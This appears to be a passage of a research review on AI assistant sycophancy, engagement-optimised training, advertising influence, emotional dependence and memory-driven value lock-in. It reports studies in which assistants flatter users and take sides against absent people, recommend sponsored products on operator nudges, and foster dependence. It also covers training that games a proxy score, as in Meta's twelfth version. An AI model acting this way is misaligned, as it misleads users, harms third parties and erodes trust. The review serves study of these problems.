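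The reply's tone, whether warm or neutral, made no difference to these judgements. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less, but it swayed them just as much. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a summary of the research, adds that participants found the affirming and disapproving models equally objective. The affirmation was often hard to spot. When one user asked about deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, the model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

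These experiments measured what people intended to do after a single session, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. The live chats also had no outside verdict on who was at fault, so some participants who became less willing to make amends may have been right. The standard of good behaviour was American, in both the forum's verdicts and the choice of participants, and people elsewhere might judge the same quarrels differently.

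Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval, so some of the difference they found may come from criticism making people humbler rather than from affirmation making them stubborn. Ibrahim and colleagues tested 1,099 people with an affirming and a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, the affirmed group did not blame the other person more than the neutral group did, or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues had left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. If that also happened in Ibrahim and colleagues' test, the two chatbots may have had much the same effect. Either way, an assistant that only stopped praising people might not make them any readier to apologise.

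Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom had twelve conversations with a chatbot about questionable personal decisions. Those who used the affirming version ended up less satisfied with their real social contacts than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people and were no more certain of their views. The difference is small, and the researchers had listed the measure in advance as exploratory. Still, it suggests that effects can build up outside the conversation, where a rating of the answer would miss them.

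### Approval in real conversations

Experiments can show that affirmation changes people's judgement, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer site of Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They used Claude models to look for three kinds of potential harm:

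- *Reality distortion*, where the assistant could lead someone to believe something false, for example by confirming that the government is watching them.
- *Value judgement distortion*, where someone leaves moral questions to the assistant, such as whether they are a good person.
- *Action distortion*, where someone hands over choices that ought to express their own values, such as what to say when ending a relationship.

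Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

All these figures describe *potential* harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user values or does next. Signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. Some of these users had sent a message the assistant wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, since people who regret a message may never tell the assistant.

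Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of potential harm, flagged conversations got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. Approval fell well below average when the transcript showed that the user had already acted on the assistant's words or moral judgement, often with regret. But it stayed above average when the user had come to believe something false, since people don't mark an answer down for a mistake they haven't noticed.

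Only some users rate conversations, and those who do may be unusual. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. The classification is also fairly rough. More than 95% of Claude's labels were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a mild case labelled as moderate would count toward that figure.

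Sharma and colleagues then checked whether a preference model favoured distorting replies as users did. They wrote 360 conversations designed to tempt an assistant into one of the three distortions, generated 32 replies to each, and had a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers choose among them. The chance that it chose a distorting reply changed little as it was given more replies to choose from. So the model did not favour distortion as the users' thumbs-up ratings did, but it did little to reduce it either. In the earlier formula, a score lead close to zero leaves an assistant's behaviour about the same.

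### The person who is not in the conversation

In the dispute over the table saw, the woman can rate her assistant's letter but the neighbour can't. If the assistant calls him selfish in the letter based only on her account, the rating leaves out the harm to him. Economists call this an *externality*, a harm or benefit to others that a person doesn't take into account when choosing what to do.

In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged, other people's thoughts and feelings were the most common subject of reality distortion, and judgements of people in the user's life were the most common kind of value judgement distortion. For example, the assistant called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

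The harm is collective because almost everyone is sometimes the absent party. Suppose each person on a street has one quarrel a year in which an assistant takes their side, and one in which an assistant takes the other person's side. Being affirmed benefits a person by 1, and going without an apology harms the other person by 2. Every conversation gets a good rating, and everybody finishes the year worse off by 1. Nobody can avoid this by switching to a stricter assistant, because they would give up the 1 and still lose the 2. The residents together determine whether people on the street can expect apologies, and no single resident's rating measures that.

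Asking the woman again a week later would only partly help. She may regret hurting the neighbour by then, but her answer would reflect his loss only as far as she knows and cares about it. It would also be wrong for an assistant to always take the absent person's side. Someone who is leaving a violent partner may need firm support, and pressing them to apologise could put them in danger. The assistant has to judge such cases from one person's account, and collecting more ratings from that person will not provide the other person's account.

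### Written principles and newer models

Many developers now train on examples generated from a constitution or model specification, a document that sets out how the assistant should behave, as well as on human ratings. Sharma and colleagues say that human feedback still plays a central part. Such a document can forbid flattery, but that is not enough to prevent it. OpenAI's specification already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the faulty update.

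A model can also do the grading in place of human raters, and some evidence suggests this could help. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) found that the models they tested were more likely to accept an opposing argument when a user raised it as an objection than when the models compared it side by side with their own answer. A model that gives in to users may therefore still judge other answers reasonably firmly.

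But the judge's instructions can bring sycophancy back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write marking schemes for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on each scheme, and on an opposite version that played the value down. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% with the original schemes and 36.9% with the opposite versions, and the gap widened throughout training. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased unwarranted agreement and others reduced it. The researchers had picked the first 20 because they seemed likely to increase it, so the experiment doesn't show how often well-meant principles reward flattery.

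Some newer models do much better than the ones Cheng and colleagues tested. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement. The rate of unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%, and some Claude models were near the low end. This range suggests that training on approval does not inevitably produce heavy sycophancy, although the study does not show which training methods made the difference. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, already have successors.

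Personalisation can undo part of this progress. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message, unwarranted agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase occurred in all 14 models and ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and the user's own profile had a weaker effect when a long conversation separated it from the message.

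The users in this test were fictional, and their profiles were tidier than a real assistant's memory is likely to be, so the size of the effect in daily use is unknown. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that an assistant might leave the profile out when a question calls for correction. The assistant would have to recognise such questions, and people who are sure they are right seldom ask to be corrected.

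## How business incentives push assistants towards engagement

Raters and users can push an assistant towards affirmation even if no one at the company wants that. But the company also has to make money from the assistant, and how it does so affects which reactions it measures and which version it keeps.

### From income to behaviour

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: consumer subscriptions, business contracts, advertising and usage fees from developers. Subscriptions bring in money when customers renew, usage fees depend on how much text a model processes, and advertisers pay when people see an ad, click on it or buy something. Companion products, which offer an AI character to talk to, can charge subscriptions or carry ads, but they depend especially on return visits because their users come mainly for the conversation.

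Suppose an assistant could settle a question in three messages or stretch it to nine, and each message costs the company 1 cent. If a developer pays 3 cents a message, the company makes 6 cents from the short conversation and 18 from the long one. If ads bring in 2 cents a message, it makes 3 cents or 9. A customer with a $20 monthly subscription pays the same either way, so the long conversation costs the company an extra 6 cents, or 60 cents for ten such conversations a month. But a subscription can also reward engagement, because the company gets the 60 cents back if those conversations raise the chance that the customer renews by three percentage points.

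Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that usage-based prices and retention targets reward further interaction even when the user would be better off with less. These incentives can change an assistant's behaviour in two ways. In an A/B test, the company gives a new version to some randomly chosen users and keeps it if usage or retention improves. The company can also retrain the model on conversations that scored well on the same measures. If versions that end each answer with a question hold users longer, they will do better in the tests, even if nobody told the assistant to keep people talking.

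### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

Companies seldom describe this process in detail, but Meta did in March 2026. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company developed the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team went through 15 versions in 15 months, starting in January 2024, with engagement as their stated goal.

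The two measures are *breadth*, the average share of periods in the test week in which a person used the characters, and *depth*, the average amount of use among people who used them at all. The results are relative changes, so if people with the old model were active in 20% of periods, an 8.8% gain in breadth would bring that to just under 22%.

A week of use doesn't give a score to any particular reply, so the team needed a stand-in that did. Each cycle went roughly like this:

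1. Meta released a model, collected conversations, and filtered out those that raised safety or privacy problems.
2. Annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and Meta trained preference models on their choices. Other models learned to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes.
3. Meta generated several replies to recent messages, kept high-scoring ones as training examples, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores further.
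4. In a seven-day live test, typically 10% of traffic went to the new model and 10% to the current one.

Seven of the eight models released after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement, with the largest gains being 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. A model trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations achieved 10.6% more depth than one trained on older prompts. Breadth rose by 2.1% with a version that could send an image without being asked when the model determined that it would enrich the chat, although that version included other improvements.

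The twelfth version failed to increase engagement. The preference model trained on user conversations scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, above the usual 50–65%, yet depth of engagement fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Training had produced replies that scored well without engaging people, and many of them were full of emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

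Meta also did not use reinforcement learning to optimise directly for users' reactions. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common, so a model trained on those reactions would learn to flatter. Meta still used the predictions of thumbs-ups and further messages to help choose training examples. Its other safeguards included automatically blocking unsafe messages and having testers try to provoke bad behaviour before each release.

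Some side effects were good. The characters broke their creators' instructions in 5.8% of test replies by the eighth version, down from 26.6% in the second, and they refused far fewer harmless requests. But the seventh version scored lower than the Llama model it started from on a hard mathematics test (50.5% against 68.0%) and a programming test (66.6% against 86.0%). The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60% over the whole project, while the share of preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18%. This could mean that the characters became kinder, or less willing to object.

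These characters are mostly for entertainment, so a person who spends longer with a funny one may be getting what they wanted. People may also use a character more because the chat is harder to stop, as in the model of the two selves, and a seven-day count doesn't distinguish between these causes. Meta's 65% limit keeps training from optimising for an inaccurate prediction of engagement. None of the published measures shows whether the people who talked more were better off.

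### Advertising and the promise of independent answers

Meta says it may use people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads across its apps, so a conversation can be worth money to an advertising company even if no ad appears in it. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared the official positions of the main companies in May 2026:

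| Assistant | Commercial content | What the company says |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads below answers on the free and cheapest paid plans | Ads carry labels and do not influence answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below answers, with a line explaining the link to the conversation | Ads are separate from the answer |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some countries, within the AI summary | Google's existing auctions choose the ads |
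| Meta AI | Help with shopping | Conversations may inform ads elsewhere; Meta discloses no paid placement in answers |
| Perplexity | Product listings and purchases | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among the products |
| Claude | None | Advertisers do not influence answers, and there are no unrequested product placements |

ChatGPT's advertising has grown quickly since it began in February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published in October, puts the total at 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. Annualised revenue, which projects recent income over a full year, reached $1 billion by the end of August. It reached $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), though holiday shopping may have inflated that figure. Most campaigns now bid for clicks or for results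 such as purchases, so a five-minute conversation about sofas may earn more than an hour-long one about a divorce. This gives OpenAI a reason to want more conversations about shopping, as well as more conversation overall.

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads will not influence answers, that it will not optimise for time spent, and that users will always be able to pay for a version without ads. The software reflects the first promise. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a system, separate from the one that generates answers, in which another language model reads the chat and suggests suitable ads.

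This separation covers how each answer is written, but not the choice of model. Suppose OpenAI tested two versions and kept the one whose users talked more about things to buy. Advertising would then have shaped the assistant, even though no ad had influenced any single answer. There is no public evidence that OpenAI does this, and its pledge to put trust and user experience ahead of revenue would seem to rule it out. But outsiders could verify that only by seeing how the company chooses between versions. The promise about time spent also leaves out other measures of engagement, such as return visits.

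Advertising rules can change as well. In January OpenAI said that ads would not appear near topics such as health. By August, after four rule changes since March, it allowed some health and finance ads (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*). The two rules are compatible, since an ad for vitamins could appear under a recipe, but the restrictions have loosened. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, compared the modest first ads to early ones on Google and Facebook and noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and objectives. In August OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT.

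Qiu and Mei worry less about labelled ads than about influence that people can't see. An advertiser might pay for a product to appear in an answer, for a whole category of product to sound attractive, for the user to take some action, or for a gradual change in what the user likes. They define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

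Here x is the assistant recommending a product or the user selecting it, u is the user's preferences and c is the conversation. The term do(π) means that someone intervenes on the assistant for commercial reasons, and do(∅) means that nobody does. If an assistant would recommend a certain hotel to 12% of similar users without the intervention and to 20% with it, the influence is 8 percentage points. Measuring this influence requires a version of the assistant without the intervention, which users don't have.

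Operators can easily get models to favour sponsors. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits an earlier study by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle nudge from the operator. The independence of an assistant's answers therefore depends on the operator choosing not to interfere. Users can protect themselves to some extent by asking for a table. In the 2026 paper, a request of about thirty tokens (word fragments) defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. But users have to suspect something before they ask, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) reports that they often fail to recognise ads in chatbot answers even when the answer discloses them. Outside tools can also place ads in the results an assistant reads, whatever the assistant's maker has promised.

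### Emotional support

An assistant that people turn to when upset is much harder to judge than a hotel, where they can at least compare prices. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, studied 18 adults in the United States who already used general chatbots at least once a week for their mental or emotional health. All 18 gave an initial interview, eight kept a diary for four weeks, seven joined focus groups and eight gave a final interview.

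Most of these users had started with work, study or planning and had drifted into personal matters, often without noticing. Many had trouble getting other help. One couldn't afford $200 for therapy, or even an online service's reduced rate. Others did not want to burden their friends. They valued being able to talk to the chatbot at any hour without being judged, and doing so helped them put feelings into words. For most, the chatbot filled gaps in the support they had rather than replacing it.

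The same people also described harm. Diary entries recorded sessions of up to four hours. One man who had built a romantic companion noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" when he cut back, and called it an addiction. A woman said the chatbot's constant questions made her spiral further, until talking to a human therapist resolved the issue. Several told the chatbot to stop, but it still sent the last message. Some wrote standing instructions against flattery, but had to keep working to stop the chatbot from reverting to agreement. They knew about these problems, but most kept using the chatbot because giving it up meant losing support they could afford.

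Vecchione and colleagues conclude that companies optimise these systems for engagement and that dependence is a predictable result. Their interviews support the second claim better than the first. Participants could report that every answer ended with a question, but they couldn't know why. A company might have wanted longer chats, or raters might have liked offers of further help. The study also recruited regular users and had no comparison group, so it can't show how common such dependence is or whether these people would have done better without a chatbot. But it does weaken the idea that people who keep using a chatbot approve of it.

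### Reasons for restraint

According to Tech Policy Press, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI over some of these harms on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. A court could find that OpenAI misled people about safety without finding that the pursuit of engagement caused any harm.

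Companies also have reasons not to maximise engagement, since lawsuits and a bad reputation are expensive. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days even though trial users had liked it. Customers who pay for an assistant at work usually want the job finished, and they can switch to another if it wastes their time. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* reports that the company says it wants people to use ChatGPT when it helps and leave it alone when it doesn't.

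Current income gives this some support. Advertising brings in $3 billion a year, or $2.50 for each of 1.2 billion weekly users. Someone who pays the US price of $8 a month for ChatGPT Go, the cheapest paid plan, brings in $96 a year, as much as the advertising from about 38 average users. OpenAI would be foolish to drive away many subscribers to show more ads. However, the average includes people who see no ads, and advertising income tripled between August and December.

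The risk of losing users restrains a company most when users can tell that something is wrong and have somewhere else to go. A company that buys a coding assistant can check its performance by counting finished tasks. But a flattered user may not see a problem, and Vecchione and colleagues' participants often had no good alternative. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that early ads had no effect on its measures of trust and that few people dismissed them. This is mildly reassuring about labelled ads, but the figures would be just as good if users were influenced without noticing.

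Companies also make written commitments. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its model specification, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. An assistant that cultivated dependence would be hard to reconcile with human agency or care. But the foundation is faithfulness, which means that models should serve what people value, within OpenAI's firm limits and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value.

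When someone asks for reassurance for the tenth time in an evening, the request is clear, but the model must judge whether caring for that person calls for a different response. OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance because it believes that more capable models need to use judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. This may well produce better answers, but it could leave outsiders with fewer specific rules to check. If several versions of a model satisfy the Model Spec, OpenAI can still use a live test to choose the one that people use most.

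### Training for well-being

Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider offer at least one widely accessible mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in and choose a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would give brief reasons when it pushed back, and users could overrule it. Providers would also have to disclose what each mode optimises for.

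Anderson and colleagues give the example of a person who keeps asking whether someone's silence means a loss of romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. A rater would like it every time, but over several weeks it can keep the person from facing the truth. The paper suggests three kinds of training signal that might catch this. The least demanding is to score single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. A more demanding option is to use a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The most demanding is to ask people days or weeks later about regret or clarity, and to prefer whole conversations that ended well.

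They acknowledge that follow-up questions could invade people's privacy and that any idea of well-being includes contested values. They would therefore make the mode voluntary and collect as little data as possible. They add that companies that train for engagement already influence people's long-term outcomes without checking them. That is a fair reply, but it does not solve the measurement problem, and a model trained on a well-being score can exploit it as readily as any other score.

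A model that is rewarded for considering other people's perspectives could add "he may see it differently" to a letter that is otherwise just as harsh. A model that predicts well-being could fail as Meta's twelfth version did, when the predicted score rose but actual engagement fell. Meta discovered the problem in a week because it could measure actual use. A company that had to wait months to learn how its users' lives were going would discover such a problem much later, and would have data from fewer people.

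Reported regret can also be gamed more subtly. If the woman with the noisy neighbour sends him a cruel letter, the assistant can lower her regret by helping her apologise or by persuading her that he deserved it. Persuading her is easier, and it would improve her score even though it left the neighbour worse off. Anderson and colleagues call for limits on harm to other people, which might rule out that kind of persuasion.

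Suppose 100 people try the company's well-being mode, and 50 end up better off and 50 worse off. If 30 of those who are worse off quit, and the company surveys only the people who remain, it will find that 50 out of 70, or 71%, are better off. It could avoid this by surveying everyone who started, including those who quit. It could also keep some of the answers out of training as an independent check. Both would cost money, and the second would leave useful training data unused.

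## How an assistant's memory can hold people to their past values

Over several months, some people come to want different things. They may care more about their family than about promotion, or less about winning arguments. An assistant with a long memory still has a record of what they wanted before. If it keeps using that record to frame choices and draft messages, it could slow this change. The extreme case is *value lock-in*, in which people's values stay close to what they were and adapt slowly or not at all.

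In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind studied this risk with a mathematical model of a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. They built on *Constructive Alignment* (2026), in which Kanwal and Tran treat one user's preferences as something an AI system can change through its actions and the way it presents information. The DeepMind results come from equations and simulations, with no data about real users, so they show what would follow if people and assistants influenced each other as the model assumes.

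### Three moving positions

The model treats a set of values as a position in a space. One axis might stand for the weight someone gives to tradition, and another for the weight they give to independence. Each user has three positions:

- V is the values the user holds now.
- M is the assistant's picture of those values, inferred from past use.
- E is the values that would serve the user best in current conditions.

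E moves because conditions change, such as when a population ages or a farming society industrialises. Tomašev and colleagues regard norms largely as solutions to problems of living together. For instance, a rule of silence on Sunday mornings suits a street where everyone works from Monday to Saturday, but works less well once half the residents work shifts.

Two rules give the positions at the next step:

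- M(next) = M + λ(V − M)
- V(next) = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

The assistant's picture of the user's values moves a fraction λ of the way towards their actual values. The user's values move a fraction w of the way towards E through experience, but also a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's picture, which is based on the past. The full model adds small random changes and a pull towards the average values of the user's social contacts.

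The paper calls α "alignment strength" but acknowledges in a footnote that this may not be standard usage. "Influence strength" is a better name, because α affects only how strongly conversation with the assistant shapes the user's values. The simulated assistants carry out delegated tasks faithfully whatever the value of α.

Suppose E moves at a steady speed v. Eventually the user and the assistant also move at speed v, each some distance behind. For M to keep up that speed, λ(V − M) has to equal v, so the assistant is v/λ behind the user. It therefore pulls the user backwards by αv/λ at each step. To keep moving at speed v, the user's learning has to make up for that pull as well, so w(E − V) = v + αv/λ. This gives:

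user's lag behind E = (α + λ)v / (λw)

The table uses the paper's default speed of change (v = 0.002) and rate of learning (w = 0.05):

| Influence (α) | Assistant's updating rate (λ) | User's lag | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 40 |

People lag behind even without an assistant's influence, because learning takes time. An assistant with the default settings doubles the lag, and one with five times the influence makes it six times as long. Updating the assistant's memory faster removes most of the added lag, because the assistant then pulls people towards more recent values.

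Tomašev and colleagues prove that total error rises with every increase in α, so any fixed level of influence adds some error. The resulting loss of utility can be small. In their formula a person's utility is exp(−2 × distance²), which gives 0.997 to someone 0.04 behind E and 0.89 to someone 0.24 behind. They chose the settings rather than measuring them, so the table shows how the quantities depend on one another but doesn't measure how far a real assistant holds people back.

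### Trust, sudden change and slow institutions

In the model, people can keep using an assistant that holds them back. They use it with probability exp(−γ × gap²), where the gap is the distance between V and M and γ is normally 5. This means they notice when the assistant no longer fits them, but not when they have fallen behind along with it. With steady change the gap is v/λ, or 0.02, however strong the influence is, so a user who is 0.24 behind E still uses the assistant 99.8% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*.

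Sycophancy makes the problem worse by hiding the gap between a person's current values and the ones the assistant remembers. The model represents this by multiplying γ, which sets how strongly the gap reduces use, by (1 − s), where s measures how sycophantic the assistant is. Without sycophancy, a gap of 0.5 would cut use to 29%, but at s = 0.8 use would stay at 78%.

The paper's discussion describes a loop in which trust leads to use, use leads to influence, and influence keeps people's values where they are. The equations leave out the link from use to influence. Use affects the user's utility, because the assistant performs delegated tasks according to its outdated picture of the user, but it does not affect α, the strength of the assistant's pull. A simulated user who has almost stopped using the assistant is therefore pulled as strongly as before. This hardly matters when change is slow,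 since use barely falls. But after a sudden change, people who gave up an outdated assistant should escape its influence, so the model probably overstates how long they would take to recover.

Tomašev and colleagues represent a sudden change, such as a technological breakthrough or an ecological crisis, as a jump in E. The assistant's picture stays near the old position at first, so it pulls the user back when the user needs to move. If nothing else changes after the jump, the two update rules with default settings and no influence (α = 0) leave less than 1% of the distance to cover after 120 steps. The remaining distance is 6% at α = 0.1 and 37% at α = 0.5. Raising λ to 0.5 while α stays at 0.5 reduces it to 5%.

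In one of the paper's simulations, strongly influenced users were still far from E at the end of such a period and were still using their assistants heavily. The paper describes them as trapped, but its appendix proves that disturbances always die away in the basic model, so these users would eventually reach E. Lock-in here means a long delay, which may do a great deal of harm if the next crisis comes before they reach it.

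The population's values can also shape conditions, since laws and customs follow opinion to some extent. A further version of the model makes E move towards the population's average values at a rate κ, in addition to an outside push of speed v. The speed at which everything then moves is:

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

With κ = 0.05 and the other settings unchanged, society moves at half the speed of the outside push if assistants have no influence (α = 0), a third at α = 0.1, and a seventh at α = 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this *double stagnation*, because people whose values change slowly also slow the institutions that respond to them. Another variant suggests the effect would be worse in a network where a few people whose values are stuck have far more connections than everyone else.

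At α = 0.5, people in the slowed-down society are only 0.034 behind E, compared with 0.24 when institutions ignore them. Oddly, they are better off by the paper's own measure of utility, because the norms they have to keep up with have hardly moved. Slower change is a loss only if the outside push was towards something better, and the measure can't show whether it was.

### Making the pull adjustable

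The paper's remedy is to let influence weaken when the user has fallen behind and return to normal once the user has caught up. In the equations below, d is the distance between V and E, α₀ and λ₀ are the normal settings, and the other letters set how strongly the system reacts:

- change in α = −ηαd² + c(α₀ − α)
- λ = λ₀ + hd²

In a simulated crisis, an assistant with a fixed α of 0.8 kept its user close to their old values, while the adjustable version let the user adapt. When only α changed, the assistant's picture of the user's values stayed near the old position and pulled the user part of the way back once α recovered. Raising λ at the same time as changing α prevented this.

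Both equations depend on how far the user's values are from the best values to hold. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would have to estimate this from some other signal. That is a serious obstacle, because a company that picked the signal would also pick the direction in which its users ought to change. If it used return visits or reported satisfaction, it would bring back the problems with those measures.

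An assistant that updates quickly is less likely to hold the woman with the noisy neighbour to last year's values, but more likely to mistake a passing mood for a lasting change in them. If she is furious one Sunday, the assistant's picture of her moves halfway towards fury at λ = 0.5 and a tenth of the way at λ = 0.1. The paper warns that quick adjustment could make the system swing back and forth, and that the idea may be hard to put into practice reliably.

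### Assistants that inform, and changes worth resisting

The result that more influence is always worse depends on the assumption that the assistant can pull users only towards their own past. The paper cites several experiments as evidence that AI can influence people. In one, an opinionated writing assistant shifted users' views on policy. In another, GPT-4 argued more persuasively than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the other person. In a third, short conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In none of these did the AI pull people towards their own earlier positions, and in the conspiracy experiment it moved them away from deeply held beliefs.

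The model is easy to extend to cover assistants that also tell people about current conditions. This extension is not in the paper. If such information moves the user a further fraction b of the way towards E at each step, the lag becomes:

(α + λ)v / (λ(w + b))

At α = 0.1, a b of 0.05 brings the lag back to 0.04, its value with no influence. In general, the harm cancels out when b = αw/λ. At α = 0.5, b must be 0.25, which means the assistant would have to teach its user five times as much about current conditions as the user learns unaided. A moderately influential assistant could plausibly do more good than harm, but a very influential one with an outdated picture would need to be remarkably informative to do the same.

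Tomašev and colleagues model the opposite case, in which the assistant filters what the user learns. If the user sees an equal mixture of E and the assistant's own picture, the lag at α = 0.1 rises from 0.08 to 0.18. In the dispute over the table saw, the assistant would be informing the woman if it mentioned that working hours on the street have changed, but filtering what she learns if it searched only for noise regulations because she has complained before.

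The model also assumes that people ought to move towards E, and its equations are the same whether a society is becoming more tolerant or turning against a minority. Tomašev and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations and give the erosion of human rights protections as an example of a change that people would be right to resist.

Suppose a panic moves E for ten steps and then passes. With the default settings and no influence, people move 40% of the way towards the panic before it ends. With α at 0.5, they move only 14% of the way. This slowness protects people from bad changes but also delays good ones, and an assistant that has data only on V, M and the speed of change cannot tell which kind is happening.

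### Why groups become alike in the model

The paper also considers groups whose circumstances differ but don't change, so that different values suit each group. It shows that strong social influence draws all the groups towards the average, collapsing the differences between them. The assistants don't affect this final outcome, because when conditions are stable, each assistant eventually catches up with its user. M then equals V, and the assistant's pull, α(M − V), is zero. The outcome depends only on the balance between learning from one's own circumstances and conforming to other people.

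Even that result depends on who influences whom. Distinct groups survived in another simulation, where people regularly dropped contacts whose values had become too different from their own and connected with the ten people most like themselves.

Assistants do matter in a variant where the developer gives all of them some values of its own, for example through a constitution. The variant adds a second pull to the assistant's picture, of strength k, towards a fixed point C. The picture then settles somewhere between the user's values and the developer's, so it keeps drawing the user towards C even when nothing else is changing. Take two groups whose best values are +1 and −1, with C halfway between them at 0. The first group ends up at:

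w / (w + αk/(λ + k) + 2s)

Here s is the strength of social influence between the groups, and the second group ends up at the same distance on the other side of zero. With w = 0.05 and α and λ both at 0.1, the formula gives:

| Social influence (s) | Developer's pull (k) | Where the groups end up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 and −1 |
| 0.05 | 0 | +0.33 and −0.33 |
| 0 | 0.1 | +0.50 and −0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | +0.25 and −0.25 |

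In the third row, two groups become more alike without ever meeting. In a variant where assistants learn from each other's output, their pictures of two unconnected users also converge, and each assistant's picture of its own user becomes permanently inaccurate.

Some convergence may be welcome, since a developer's shared values could include honesty or a refusal to help with cruelty. The model doesn't capture that benefit because any move away from a group's own best values is scored as a loss. It shows how *homogenisation*, a fall in the variety of views across a population, could happen, but not that it has happened. Tomašev and colleagues present the model as a low-effort way to choose which questions to study with more realistic simulations and with real people.

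### How well memories keep up

The model uses a single number, λ, for how quickly an assistant detects that its user has changed, but real memory systems update some things much better than others.

People often don't announce a change. Someone who has told an assistant that they live in Seattle may later mention setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which a later remark made an earlier memory out of date without contradicting it, with both remarks buried in long chat histories. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 15.7%. When the change concerned the same fact, as in the Seattle case, Gemini recognised it 92% of the time if asked directly. If the question assumed the old fact was still true, Gemini objected only 30% of the time.

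One memory system retrieved the new information for most questions but still tended to answer from the old entry. When that system stored a new remark, it often recalled the old entry too, but marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. Chao and colleagues then built a system that decides, whenever it stores something new, which older memories are still valid. This raised one small model's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Slow updating therefore seems to be partly a fault that engineers can fix, and newer models may already do better.

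Remembering facts about a user can conflict with updating them. *DynamicMem* (2026), a test that follows simulated users over 15 months and 16 apps, found that the mechanisms that preserve stable facts also tend to block the replacement of facts that have changed. None of the five memory systems it tested was good at both preserving and updating facts.

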